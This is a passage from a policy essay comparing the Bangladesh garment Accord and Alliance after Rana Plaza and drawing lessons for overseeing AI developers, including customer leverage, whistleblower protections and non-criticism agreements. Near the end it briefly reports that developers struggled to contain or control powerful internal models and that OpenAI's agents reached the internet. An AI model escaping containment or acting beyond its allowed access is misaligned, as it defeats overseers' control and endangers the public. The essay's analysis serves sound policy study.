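This could mean that the worst factories had already left and the others were taking warnings more seriously. The labour-rights groups blame the factory owners who sit on the RSC's board. The groups object to a 2022 rule that lets the chief safety officer delay the third stage for a factory that has fixed 90% of its initial hazards or shown "willingness/cooperativeness". Their objection to the 90% threshold is strong, since a missing alarm could easily be among the 10% not yet fixed. Their objection to the cooperativeness criterion is less fair, because a factory must demonstrate it through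 "consistent good progress" on the outstanding repairs.

The groups' evidence on exports is more damaging. In 2019 the Accord stopped automatically punishing an owner's other factories when one was expelled. In return, the owners' associations agreed to withdraw a customs document that the expelled factory needed to import materials duty-free. The deadline was four weeks, but they took more than 13 months on average. If they missed it, brands were supposed to stop buying from the owner's other factories too, but the RSC never imposed this penalty.

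Shipping records showed that 44 of 57 expelled factories were still exporting more than 60 days later. At least 13 of them shipped to Accord brands, including Inditex and Carrefour. If the records are right, some brands were breaking a promise that the unions could enforce through arbitration.

Factory owners also have complaints. Mohammad Hatem, who leads an association of knitwear manufacturers and sits on the RSC's board, said that owners waited months for engineers to return, and that engineers kept finding new faults after five inspections. Hatem also said in The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy* that the board had recently decided to allow no new findings after three inspections. The complaint about delays is fair, because owners cannot get credit for a repair until someone has checked it. But a ban on new findings would be dangerous, because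 follow-up visits account for 39% of all the hazards in the RSC's records, and a building can develop a fault after its third inspection.

### Who could withhold business from an AI developer

AI developers need less help paying for repairs than Bangladeshi factories did. For a developer, the main drawback of fixing a safety problem is usually the delay, while its competitors carry on. It is also harder to find someone who could threaten to take business away from a developer, as the brands did with factories.

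Cloud providers could act fastest, because a developer that lost its computing power could neither train its next model nor run its current ones. But Amazon and Google both supply computing power to Anthropic and own shares in it, and Microsoft has the same two ties to OpenAI. A cloud provider that dropped a leading developer would also struggle to find another customer of that size, whereas a brand that dropped a factory could send the order to another one.

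Chip makers could find other buyers more easily when chips are scarce. But chips keep working after delivery, so a maker can only refuse future orders. Refusing them would slow a developer's growth but wouldn't stop it from using a dangerous model it had already trained.

A large AI customer can switch developers, as a brand can switch factories, but losing one contract would do little harm to a developer with thousands of customers. The Accord solved this problem by making all its brands leave a factory together. A group of large AI customers could agree to stop buying from any developer that failed an independent inspection. They would need legal advice, since competition law restricts joint boycotts of a supplier. They would also have little reason to care about a model the developer used only internally, unless the agreement covered it.

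Insurers could charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. This would work best if a law or a major customer required insurance. For the worst disasters, though, the damage could exceed any policy and bankrupt the developer, so a higher premium would reflect only part of the risk. Insurers also have few past AI accidents to base prices on.

Governments can put pressure on careless developers in several of these ways at once, because they buy AI services, control exports of advanced chips and can make insurance compulsory. But they can also use these powers to punish a developer for taking safety precautions.

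This is close to what happened between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

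The month before, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

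The Pentagon has a serious argument, since an army cannot easily rely on a supplier that might restrict its product in the middle of a war. But it could have bought from someone else without labelling the company a threat. Other developers now have reason to think that limiting how customers use their models could lose them more than one contract.

The Accord's brands could also have abused their power over suppliers, but a factory owner lost all the brands' business at once only after engineers had found a hazard under a published standard and the owner had ignored repeated warnings. In the Pentagon dispute, the customer itself decided what counted as a fault. An agreement among AI customers should leave that decision to an independent inspector. The customers could also promise to keep their contracts with a developer that delays a release for safety, much as article 23 kept orders going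 to factories under repair. Otherwise, a careful developer might lose those contracts to a rival that had skipped the safety work.

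## Complaints, refusal of unsafe work and protection from retaliation

The Accord's engineers visited each factory every three or four months. Between visits, only the people who worked there could notice a newly locked exit or a widening crack. According to IndustriALL, workers at Rana Plaza raised the alarm, but managers told them the building was safe. Unions and brands wrote articles 13 to 18 of the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* so that workers in that position could refuse to go in, complain to someone outside the factory, and keep their jobs.

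### When a worker could refuse

Under article 15, brands had to make their suppliers respect workers' right to refuse work without losing pay if the workers had "reasonable justification" to believe it was unsafe. This right expressly included refusing to enter or stay in a building.

The Alliance had no such rule until 1 April 2014. Its *Members Agreement Amendment 1* (2014) also required workers to have reasonable justification, in this case for believing that there was "an imminent and serious danger to his/her life". This test is close to the one in the ILO's 1981 convention on workplace safety, but it leaves out health. The convention protects workers who leave a situation that they reasonably think is an imminent and serious danger to life or health.

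Either rule would probably have covered a worker who refused to enter Rana Plaza, because large cracks had appeared the day before. The difference matters more for ordinary hazards. A locked fire exit is always unsafe, but it arguably becomes an imminent danger to life only once a fire has started, when it is too late to refuse to work. A worker who walked out over a locked exit would have had a good case under the Accord and a doubtful one under the Alliance.

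Donaghey and Reinecke report that factories could lose orders from every Accord brand for punishing workers who raised safety concerns. Under the Alliance, such punishment broke the bylaws, but each brand decided for itself whether to keep buying from the factory. When a factory failed to make repairs, the Alliance suspended it from doing business with all members, so it could have done the same for retaliation.

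| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| When a worker could refuse | Reasonable belief that the work is unsafe | Reasonable belief in an imminent and serious danger to life |
| Penalty for retaliation | Loss of every signatory brand's orders | Each brand decides |
| Complaints | Accord staff investigate and publish the outcome | Helpline passes the problem to managers, and engineers help with serious dangers |
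| Safety committees | At least half workers, chosen by the union or by election | Half workers, as Bangladeshi law requires |
| Pay during a closure | Up to six months, from the factory owner | Up to four months, half of it from the brands |

Workers seem to have rarely tested the right to refuse. In May 2015 a union alleged that Mondol Fashions had dismissed someone for refusing unsafe work. According to the Accord's log of closed complaints, its staff investigated and decided that no refusal had taken place.

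### Two complaints about retaliation

Article 18 of the Accord required the safety inspector to set up a confidential complaints process. Accord staff investigated each complaint and could then issue a decision, which the factory had to obey if it wanted to keep its Accord customers. Anner notes that the Accord had no general mandate to protect union rights, but could act when managers retaliated over building safety or used violence against workers who were organising. Many cases therefore depended on why a manager had dismissed a worker.

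Dress and Dismatic, a factory in Dhaka, was the first real test. In 2014 its managers resisted letting workers' representatives join an inspection. Six months later, union members used the inspection report to warn the Accord about overloaded floors, and engineers arrived unannounced. Managers then forced nine workers to resign. The workers complained in March 2015, and after a six-month investigation the Accord ordered the factory to take them back and pay their lost wages. The factory did so in December.

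The workers won because the Accord had given them the engineers' report and the factory needed to keep its customers. But they went more than six months without pay, which few garment workers could manage without help.

In September 2014, the union at BEO Apparel, a supplier to the German discounter Lidl, raised concerns about a boiler and holiday bonuses, and managers sacked 48 union members. Worker Rights Consortium's *Anti-Union Firings and Violence at BEO Apparel (Bangladesh)* (2015) calls the sackings retaliation and reports that police seriously injured at least five workers during a protest outside the factory. The owner told Dhaka Tribune's *Death of a factory* (2015) that workers had stopped production and locked up two staff members, but admitted he had never heard the workers' side.

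The factory fixed the boiler, but for months the owner refused to take the workers back. International unions alerted his customers, orders fell, and in December he agreed to reinstate everyone with full pay. His junior managers then threatened to resign, saying they feared for their lives, and he withdrew the offer. On 16 February 2015, Accord negotiators and staff from Lidl's importers watched attackers beat the union's general secretary and several employees with sticks and iron bars. The Dhaka Tribune reported that at least ten people were injured on both sides.

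The owner closed BEO and a second factory, eliminating 1,300 jobs. Donaghey and Reinecke link the second closure to the Accord's rule against buying from any factory under the same ownership. On 1 March about 200 workers protested at the Accord's office, convinced that it had conspired with the union to shut their factory. They said they would rather work on the owner's terms than have no job.

The sacked workers eventually received their back pay. The Accord's log, which lists the case as "Unresolved", records that the Accord and the brands helped these workers look for new jobs, as article 14 required. It contains no record of such help for the rest of the workforce.

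Without the threat of lost orders, BEO's owner would probably not have offered to reinstate anyone. The threat had less effect on his junior managers, who seem to have been more afraid of the returning workers than of losing customers. Once the owner gave up, the penalty fell mainly on people who had done nothing wrong. The Accord could not try a smaller penalty, such as a fine, because it had no contract with the owner.

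Most safety complaints were less dramatic. After an earthquake in April 2015, people at more than a dozen factories reported cracks or other damage, and engineers usually found no imminent danger. At another factory, Mega Chois, several workers contacted the Accord because managers had continued production after engineers told them to evacuate the building, which had too few exits. The managers still refused to evacuate, and the Accord told its brands to stop buying from the factory.

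Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report finds Accord's independent complaint mechanism protects workers* describes a commitment to always act on retaliation against workers who raised safety concerns. But in at least one case in the complaint log, the Accord failed to process the complaint in time. A union had alleged in June 2015 that a factory forced out one of the union's leaders over an Accord inspection.

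### The Alliance's helpline

The Alliance made it much easier to complain. In July 2014 it opened a free helpline called Amader Kotha ("Our Voice"), which workers could call anonymously, and had factories put the number in workers' badges. Phulki, a non-profit that already ran childcare in factories, helped to win workers' trust. By October 2016 the helpline had received 98,580 calls. The Accord had received 67 complaints, 24 of them from unions, although it covered about twice as many factories.

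These totals measure different things, since a complaint to the Accord could lead to a formal investigation while a call to the helpline might just be a question. Only 21% of the issues callers reported were about safety, but these included fires, locked exits and cracked columns. If even one call in a hundred had reported a real hazard, the helpline would have received nearly 1,000 such reports. The Accord's process was slow and hard to use without a union, and few factories had one.

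About two-thirds of calls to the helpline came from outside the workplace. Donaghey and Reinecke take this as evidence that the helpline did little to help workers raise problems together at the factory, but callers may also just not have wanted a supervisor to overhear. Two-thirds of the callers were men, which is more worrying because most garment workers are women.

The helpline's main weakness was that its staff passed most problems to the factory's managers, and if the managers punished the caller, each brand decided whether to act. The Alliance later reported more than 233,000 calls and said that over 80% of substantive issues had been resolved (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Alliance plans on transitioning worker helpline to independent initiative*). These are the Alliance's own figures, and they don't show whether the callers were satisfied.

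Workers came to use the Accord's complaints process much more. Karim (2019), in *Complaints about safety in Bangladesh factories hit a high in 2018*, reported 662 complaints for 2018. By November 2025 the total had passed 4,000, including complaints about harassment, forced overtime and maternity benefits, according to the International Accord's *Expansion of the Worker Complaints Mechanism in Bangladesh* (2025). IndustriALL counted 1,831 complaints resolved by April 2026.

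When the pandemic closed factories in 2020, many workers complained to the Accord about unpaid wages or lost jobs. Because these complaints were not about safety, the Accord often forwarded them to the factory, the brands and the unions without investigating. The planned expansion to cover such complaints stalled, and BGMEA asked its members not to respond to letters about them, as Just Style reports. Yet almost four-fifths of the issues workers had raised on the Alliance's helpline were unrelated to safety, so there is clearly demand for a broader process.

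### Pay when a factory closed

A worker may keep quiet about a dangerous building because she cannot afford to lose her pay if it closes. Article 13 dealt with this by requiring brands to make their suppliers keep paying workers for up to six months while a factory was shut for repairs. If a factory closed for good, workers were entitled to four months' pay.

The Accord wanted factory owners to pay, partly so that they could no longer take the profits and abandon their workers. Unions negotiated with each owner and asked brands to press the owners, which some were slow to do. Donaghey and Reinecke describe the results at eight factories that shut. Workers at one factory received everything they were owed, and workers at three others received two to three months' pay. The other four cases were still unsettled. Negotiations at one factory had lasted more than a year, partly because a union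 friendly to management had accepted less than the legal minimum.

Alliance brands paid workers up to two months' wages directly from a common fund, often within days. The factory owner was supposed to pay another two months' wages, but it is unclear how often this happened. Two months' pay was almost as much as workers at three of the Accord's factories eventually got, and because it came quickly, the Alliance's workers could look for new jobs without running out of money. Even some unions that had signed the Accord told Donaghey and Reinecke that they preferred the Alliance's speed.

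The Accord's approach gave unions practice in negotiating, which might help workers in later disputes, but it was little use to a worker who had to pay rent that month. The brands could have advanced the money from a common fund and then made the factory owner repay it.

### An experiment with safety committees

The Alliance also took part in the best test of whether giving workers a formal say makes factories safer. In July 2013 Bangladesh began to require factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee, with equal numbers of workers and managers. Owners resisted, and the government took more than two years to publish detailed rules and then did little to enforce them. Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* tested what happened when the brands enforced the law instead.

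The experiment ran in 2017 and 2018 at 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. Boudreau randomly assigned 41 factories to the Alliance's enforcement programme and made the other 43 wait. All but one already had a committee on paper, but only 15% of the committees had ever carried out a risk assessment.

At the 41 factories, two workers and two managers from each committee received two days of training. Each committee then wrote a six-month plan and had to send the Alliance evidence within a few days of completing each task. Alliance staff checked by phone, email and visits. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence moved closer to suspension by all the Alliance's brands.

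Researchers visited the factories before the programme, about five months later, and again after nine or ten months. Four factories dropped out, leaving 80. The table gives the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. Researchers usually regard an effect of 0.2 as small.

| Outcome | About five months | Nine to ten months |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | +0.22 | +0.22 |
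| Safety indicators | +0.16 | +0.08, not statistically significant |
| Job satisfaction and mental well-being | −0.14 | +0.07, not statistically significant |
| Wages, employment and productivity | No clear effect | No clear effect |

By the second visit, 56% of the committees in the programme had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% of the others. Factories in the programme also did better on a safety checklist that included machine guards and protective equipment. Where records were available, visits to factory clinics fell by about 15%, though this is only suggestive. Recorded injuries rose slightly, probably because workers reported more minor ones. The committees did not speed up building repairs, which often cost far more than a machine guard.

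Boudreau found no measurable reduction in wages, jobs or productivity, but could not rule out a fall in productivity of around 3%. This matters because owners had resisted the law, and because workers would have gained much less from safer factories if their pay had been cut.

The benefits were concentrated in better-managed factories, which Boudreau identified by how often managers met workers to discuss production. After five months, compliance at these factories had risen by 0.36 standard deviations and safety by 0.23. At the others the gains were only 0.08 and 0.06, though the difference in safety could be due to chance. Job satisfaction fell by 0.27 at the badly managed factories. Boudreau suggests that workers there may have learned that their employer was unwilling or unable to cooperate with them.

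The safety gain halved after the Alliance stopped its intensive checks. The gain may have faded, or the waiting factories may have caught up, since they also improved and many expected to join the programme later.

The Alliance's checks were not always reliable, either. At 13 of 36 factories in the programme, the Alliance had recorded that the committee carried out a risk assessment, but researchers found that the committee had not. At a few of these factories managers had done the assessment themselves, and a couple of factories had falsified the record.

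Still, a programme run by brands, with no unions on its board, enforced a law that the government had largely neglected, and made factories a little safer. The Alliance helped to fund the experiment but had no right to review the paper or block its release. There is no comparable experiment on the Accord. Boudreau's results are evidence against the view that only a binding contract with unions can give workers a useful say.

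Workers may have gained a better way to pass on information without gaining much power. Worker members did not report participating more in meetings, and Boudreau found little evidence that the committees gained more authority over safety. The experiment also compared one group of Alliance factories with another, so it cannot show whether the Accord's committees did better. Because no worker died at any of the factories during the study, the experiment offers no direct evidence that committees prevent disasters.

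### What AI staff can report

Employees of AI developers are much better paid than garment workers and can usually find another job, but they too need protection if they report a danger. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a breach of the law or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

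SB 53's test is closer to the Alliance's "imminent and serious danger" than to the Accord's broader test. An engineer who noticed in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet might have struggled to show that the incident could kill dozens of people. The engineer would have been better protected if OpenAI also seemed to be breaking its own safety framework or another law, because California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach to the authorities. SB 53's special protection does not cover a product designer who sees the same danger, or an outside contractor.

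The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell their directors about reports every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for a temporary order, which could take much less time than the nine months the Dress and Dismatic workers waited. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

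This last rule is useful because employers rarely admit to retaliation. BEO's managers initially blamed poor performance. In 2024, before SB 53, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had sent directors a memo about weak security. He said the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied this and said it had dismissed him for leaking information. An investigator with access to the company's records could have helped settle the dispute.

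European protection is broader. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower law has covered reports of AI Act breaches, including reports from contractors and shareholders. It also lets people go public in some cases, for example if the authorities fail to act on a report.

Developers have also set up their own channels. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and Anthropic's 2025 safety policy let staff anonymously report possible breaches of it. If Boudreau's results carry over, such channels will help most at companies whose managers already listen. Elsewhere, staff need someone outside the company to receive their complaints.

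### Agreements not to criticise

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and its documents let it threaten to take back shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, though he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it. In July 2024, Anthropic, which had used similar clauses in some severance agreements, said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. In its 2025 policy, it promised not to use such clauses to discourage staff from raising those concerns publicly.

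In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to drop agreements that stopped people from criticising the company over risks, and to let staff report anonymously to directors, regulators and an independent organisation. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because they focused on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried the employees involved conduct that was still legal. SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting reports of some catastrophic dangers even when the conduct is legal. It also prohibits contracts that prevent the reports it protects, but it does not protect disclosures to journalists.

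In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, both companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

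OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. Six days after the report, Anthropic announced its pause on releasing new advanced models. The staff's concerns may have contributed to that decision, but the timing alone does not prove it.

### Whether employees can stand in for the workers

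AI employees have more bargaining power than garment workers have had. But OpenAI's staff used theirs in 2023 to bring back Sam Altman rather than to enforce a safety promise. Many AI employees also own shares that could lose value if a model is delayed.

A right to refuse unsafe work would also achieve less in AI. A garment worker who stays out of a cracked building is safe from its collapse, but an engineer who refuses to train a dangerous model does little to reduce the danger if a colleague takes over, and most of the people at risk don't work for AI developers. A refusal would be more useful if it prompted an independent inspection, as the complaint about overloaded floors did at Dress and Dismatic. An inspector could also help when employees disagree about the danger, as those who spoke to Axios did.

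Employees are therefore well placed to raise the alarm, but others should be able to as well. A complaints process open only to employees would have excluded Hugging Face, which by OpenAI's own account raised the alarm about the July attack. The Accord's log includes complaints from unions, anonymous callers and factory managers worried about cracks in their own buildings.

Opening the process to everyone would create a different problem, because AI products have far more users than Bangladesh has garment workers, and most users' complaints would not concern catastrophic risk. Staff on the Alliance's helpline had to separate reports of urgent danger from disputes about pay. An AI helpline would need staff who did not work for the developer and could recognise a serious warning among thousands of complaints about wrong answers.

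## Whether the binding programme did better for workers

Comparing workers in the two programmes' factories is the obvious way to find out whether the Accord did more for workers than the Alliance. Kabeer, Haq and Sulaiman (2019), in *Multi-stakeholder initiatives in Bangladesh after Rana Plaza*, came closest to having the data for this comparison. In 2017 they surveyed 1,500 garment workers from 240 factories in and around Dhaka, interviewing them at home so that managers could not pick the workers or influence their answers. They then looked up which programme covered each factory and found that almost nobody worked under the Alliance alone.

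### Why the programmes are hard to tell apart

The last column of this table contains invented figures.

| Programmes at the factory | Share of workers | Number | Margin of error | Invented example: factories with clear exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord only | 29% | 435 | ±5 points | 80% |
| Both | 52.5% | About 788 | ±3 points | 80% |
| Alliance only | 1.5% | About 22 | ±21 points | 80% |
| Neither | 17% | 255 | ±6 points | 50% |

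The margins are for a yes-or-no question on which workers split evenly. If half of the 22 Alliance-only workers said yes, the true figure could be between 29% and 71%. This range is too narrow, because it assumes that the workers' answers were independent. The survey reached about six workers per factory, so these 22 probably came from around four factories, and one unusually bad factory could have changed the result.

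Studying factories that were in both programmes does not solve the problem. In the invented example, either programme on its own would raise the share of factories with clear exits from 50% to 80%. The share would also be 80% among factories in both, because each factory has only one set of exits to clear. A researcher who compared these factories with the Accord-only ones would find no difference and might conclude that the Alliance had achieved nothing, even though it was just as good as the Accord.

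A different survey could recruit enough workers from Alliance-only factories, which employed about 9% of the industry's workers, or some 350,000 people. But selection could still bias the comparison, because the Accord's brands were mostly European and the Alliance's mostly American, and each group had chosen its suppliers long before 2013. If European brands already bought from better factories, workers there would report better conditions even if the Accord had done nothing.

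Because the Alliance imitated the Accord, comparing the two programmes also understates the Accord's effect. If the Accord embarrassed the Alliance into protecting workers better, some of the benefit to Alliance workers was due to the Accord, and even a perfect comparison would leave that out.

Kabeer and colleagues therefore grouped the factories in either programme and compared them with the 17% in neither. Their results are about membership of the Accord, whether or not a factory was also in the Alliance.

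### What workers reported

Basic pay was about the same in covered and uncovered factories. But with overtime and bonuses included, workers in medium and large covered factories earned 800 to 1,000 taka a month more than those in uncovered factories of similar size. That is roughly a tenth of the average worker's total earnings of 8,993 taka. The gap was much narrower in small factories. Since hours were similar, Kabeer and colleagues infer that covered factories paid better overtime rates and larger bonuses.

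Workers in covered factories also felt more secure. About 34% thought their employer could fire them at any time, compared with 50% in uncovered factories. And 89% had a participation committee, where workers' representatives meet managers, compared with 27% in uncovered factories. Some of this difference is due to factory size, since the programmes covered 96% of workers in large factories and only 32% in small ones. But most of the differences remained after the researchers adjusted for it and for workers' sex, education and experience.

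The answers about safety are less useful than they look, because workers can see hazards such as locked exits but not structural ones such as an overstressed column. About 95% of all workers said they felt safe, but so did 88% of those in small uncovered factories, which were probably the most dangerous buildings in the survey.

Workers were also asked what had changed in their factory since Rana Plaza:

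| | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Building safety | 85% | Under 10% |
| Opportunity to complain | 65% | Under 10% |
| Pay and benefits | 59% | Under 10% |
| Job security | 47% | 11% |

Forty percent of the workers said overtime had got worse. Workers in covered factories were more likely than others to report safer buildings and better safety training, as one would expect if the programmes worked. They were less likely to report that supervisors treated them better. But 58% of the workers had joined their factory after the collapse, so many of them were describing changes they had not seen from the beginning.

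The programmes' priorities mostly matched the workers' own. More than 65% of workers rated a safe and healthy workplace as very important, along with job security, an acceptable wage and paid leave. Only 2% said the same about the right to join a union and bargain collectively, and 41% said they did not know. These answers suggest that union power was not what workers most wanted from the Accord, but only 4% reported a union in their factory, so most had little experience of what one could do. Workers, many of whom had not heard of the Accord, may also benefit from a union's legal rights over a brand without knowing about them.

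The survey does suggest that having a say matters. Workers who rated their participation committee as effective were more likely to report improvements in everything the survey asked about, including overtime. Good managers may cause both the effective committees and the improvements. Boudreau's experiment with safety committees, which avoids this problem, found smaller gains, mostly at well-managed factories.

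### Wages and conditions across the industry

The best evidence on the reforms as a whole comes from *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023). The paper uses six rounds of the government's labour force survey and estimates that, after Rana Plaza, garment workers' working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations and their wages rose by about 10%.

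An improvement of 0.80 standard deviations is large. If conditions followed a bell curve, it would move a worker from the middle of the old range to better conditions than nearly four-fifths of workers had before. *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector?* (Nagashima, 2024) uses an index that combines items such as sick leave, maternity leave, written contracts, injuries, dangerous surroundings and harassment. The index therefore measures job quality more than the structural safety of buildings.

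The researchers compared garment workers with other manufacturing workers before and after the collapse, then compared the result in four export districts (Dhaka, Gazipur, Narayanganj and Chittagong) with the result in the rest of the country. For example, if wages in the export districts rose by 30% for garment workers and 15% for other manufacturing workers, the gap would be 15 points. If the same gap elsewhere was 5 points, the estimated effect of the reforms would be 10 points.

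This removes changes that affected all manufacturing in the export districts and changes that affected garment workers equally everywhere. It depends on the assumption that the gaps would have moved in parallel without the reforms. They did so before 2013, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

The rise in wages is the opposite of what simple economic theory predicts. If employers have to pay extra to attract people to dangerous jobs, making the jobs safer should let them pay less. Nagashima suggests that garment factories may have had enough power over workers to pay less than a competitive market would require. If so, they could afford to improve both pay and conditions.

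But the programmes may not have caused the wage gains. In December 2013 the government raised the minimum wage for the least skilled garment workers by 77%, from 3,000 to 5,300 taka a month. The increase applied nationwide, so comparing districts should remove some of its effect, but not all of it if export factories obeyed the law more often than others. The study also counts every garment worker in the four districts as exposed to the reforms, whichever programme covered the factory. It cannot separate the effects of the Accord from those of the Alliance, or either from the effect of the minimum wage.

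People still sometimes quote a finding from the paper's 2019 and 2020 drafts that women's wages eventually fell. The 2020 draft compared women in the garment industry with women in a weighted mix of other industries, chosen because their wages and conditions had followed similar trends before the collapse. It did not compare export districts with the rest of the country. If women's pay in garments fell behind other industries nationwide for some unrelated reason, the drop would look like an effect of the reforms.

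The final version has the better design, and its result replaces the earlier ones. Heath (2024), in *Policy solutions to improve working conditions in export manufacturing*, also summarises the reforms as raising wages and improving conditions. The finding on conditions deserves more confidence than the finding on wages, because it appears in every version of the paper, while the wage result changed with the method. The 10% figure is an average across men and women.

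### The government's programme

The government inspected 1,549 factories that supplied neither group of brands, so its programme comes closest to being a third case. By October 2022, only 659 of them were still active in the programme, and these had completed 54% of their repairs, according to *Emerging Concerns of Occupational Safety and Health of the RMG Industry* (2023), a briefing by the Bangladeshi think tank Centre for Policy Dialogue. Three months later, the RSC, the Accord's successor in Bangladesh, reported that its factories had completed 91% of theirs.

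Both figures cover only the hazards found in the first inspections. The RSC's figure includes repairs that no engineer had checked, but the government's also overstates progress because it leaves out factories that had closed or stopped production, many of which had probably repaired very little.

The gap should not be attributed entirely to the quality of the programmes, because the government had been left with the weakest factories. Most rented their buildings, which gave them little reason to invest and made it hard to borrow, and the pandemic then left many struggling to survive. Their customers were mostly outside Europe and North America and put little pressure on them. The Centre for Policy Dialogue also blames the government and the owners' associations for not pressing the factories harder. The labour inspectorate's visits to garment factories fell from 6,227 to 3,560 in one year.

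*The Political Economy of Private and Public Regulation in Post-Rana Plaza Bangladesh* (Bair, Anner and Blasi, 2020) compares the Accord with the Sustainability Compact, under which the government had promised the EU and the ILO that it would improve safety and labour rights. It finds that the Accord achieved much more on safety. It also concludes that the government and the industry resisted the Accord's efforts to empower workers because they feared losing control over a large and cheap workforce. The Accord's expulsion is consistent with this, although the owners also had reasonable grievances.

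### Deaths and injuries

Fewer workers have died since the programmes began, but the records are poor. Mobarok (2014), in *1,841 workers killed in 12 yrs*, reports that accidents killed 1,512 garment workers between 2005 and 2013. Without the 1,135 deaths Mobarok gives for Rana Plaza, that leaves 377, or about 42 a year. Centre for Policy Dialogue gives later figures from a Bangladeshi safety organisation:

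| Year | Garment workers killed in workplace accidents |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 15 |
| 2018 | 10 |
| 2019 | 2 |
| 2020 | 1 |
| 2021 | 13 |

The average is about eight a year, down roughly four-fifths even with Rana Plaza excluded. Different organisations compiled the two sets of figures, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. For the years in between, there is only a broad total. Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh factory fires recurring nightmare* gives more than 1,300 deaths and 3,800 injuries from 2012 to 2019, and the Tazreen fire and Rana Plaza account for about 1,250 of the deaths.

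Counts of accidents are even less reliable than counts of deaths. For 2021, the fire service recorded 180 accidents in export garment factories, while Clean Clothes Campaign found 33 in news reports. The labour inspectorate is known for under-reporting. In 2020, the fire service counted 273 fires at clothing factories, but only one garment worker is recorded as having died in an accident. This is encouraging because it is consistent with workers now being able to escape, though the pandemic also closed factories for part of that year.

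The Centre for Policy Dialogue is concerned about the jump from one death in 2020 to 13 in 2021, after the Accord had handed over to the RSC. The rise is worth monitoring, but it is weak evidence that the RSC was doing a worse job than the Accord. One bad accident can cause a jump that large, and more workers died in 2017, when the Accord was in charge, than in 2021.

The yearly figures do not separate covered factories from uncovered ones. Individual accidents give some idea:

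| Accident | Dead or injured | Did the Accord or its successor cover the site? |
|---|---|---|
| Multifabs boiler explosion, 2017 | 13 dead | Yes, but not its boilers |
| Juice factory fire in Rupganj, 2021 | 52 dead | No, it did not make clothes |
| Crony gas explosion, February 2024 | 14 injured | No, though a sister factory across the street was covered |
| HDF Apparels boiler explosion, January 2025 | At least 30 injured | Yes |
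| Garment factory and chemical warehouse fire in Dhaka, October 2025 | At least 16 dead | Unclear |
| Ashulia gas explosion and fire, September 2026 | At least 9 dead | Probably, since RSC engineers inspected the site |

According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Keep all workers safe*, accidents and injuries have been rising since 2021, mostly in factories the Accord does not cover. The campaign also counted around 50 incidents between 2021 and 2025 in places such as spinning mills and warehouses, which brands do not have to include in the Accord. The campaign wants the Accord to expand, so it has a reason to stress these incidents, and it relies on news reports that miss many accidents. A fair comparison would also need the number of workers in covered and uncovered factories.

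The fire of October 2025 involved familiar failures. A locked door kept workers from reaching the roof, and the fire service said neither the factory nor the warehouse had a fire safety plan. But toxic gas from the chemicals seems to have killed people very quickly, so even a well-run factory next to that warehouse might have lost workers.

The most convincing sign of progress is the absence of very large disasters. Dhaka Tribune's *The worst industrial disasters in Bangladesh since 2005* (2022) and Gulf News' *Major industrial accidents in Bangladesh in recent years* list seven fires and collapses at garment or textile factories that each killed more than 20 people between January 2005 and April 2013, or one every 14 months. No accident at such a factory since then appears to have killed more than 20 people. At the old rate, there would have been about 11 by now.

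This is very unlikely to be luck. Even if the true rate before 2013 was only half what it seemed, the chance of no such disaster in 13 and a half years would be about 1 in 300. Something made these factories safer, but we can't tell what from this calculation.

### What did not improve

Brands kept paying less for clothes after Rana Plaza, and they wanted them sooner. In Anner's survey of suppliers, the average time factories had to fill an order fell from 93 days in 2011 to 86 a few years later. Average profit margins fell by 13%, to 7.7%, though owners who want better prices have a reason to understate their profits. The shorter deadlines help to explain why so many workers said overtime had got worse.

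Anner also reports that real wages fell by 6.5% after the minimum wage increase of December 2013. This figure comes from converting the minimum wage into dollars, which measures what it would buy in Dhaka less well than adjusting for Bangladeshi inflation. If prices had risen by 5% a year, the minimum wage would have lost nearly a fifth of its purchasing power in four years. A fall in the real minimum wage need not contradict the 10% rise that Bossavie and colleagues found, because their estimate is relative to other workers and follows actual pay, which was usually above the minimum.

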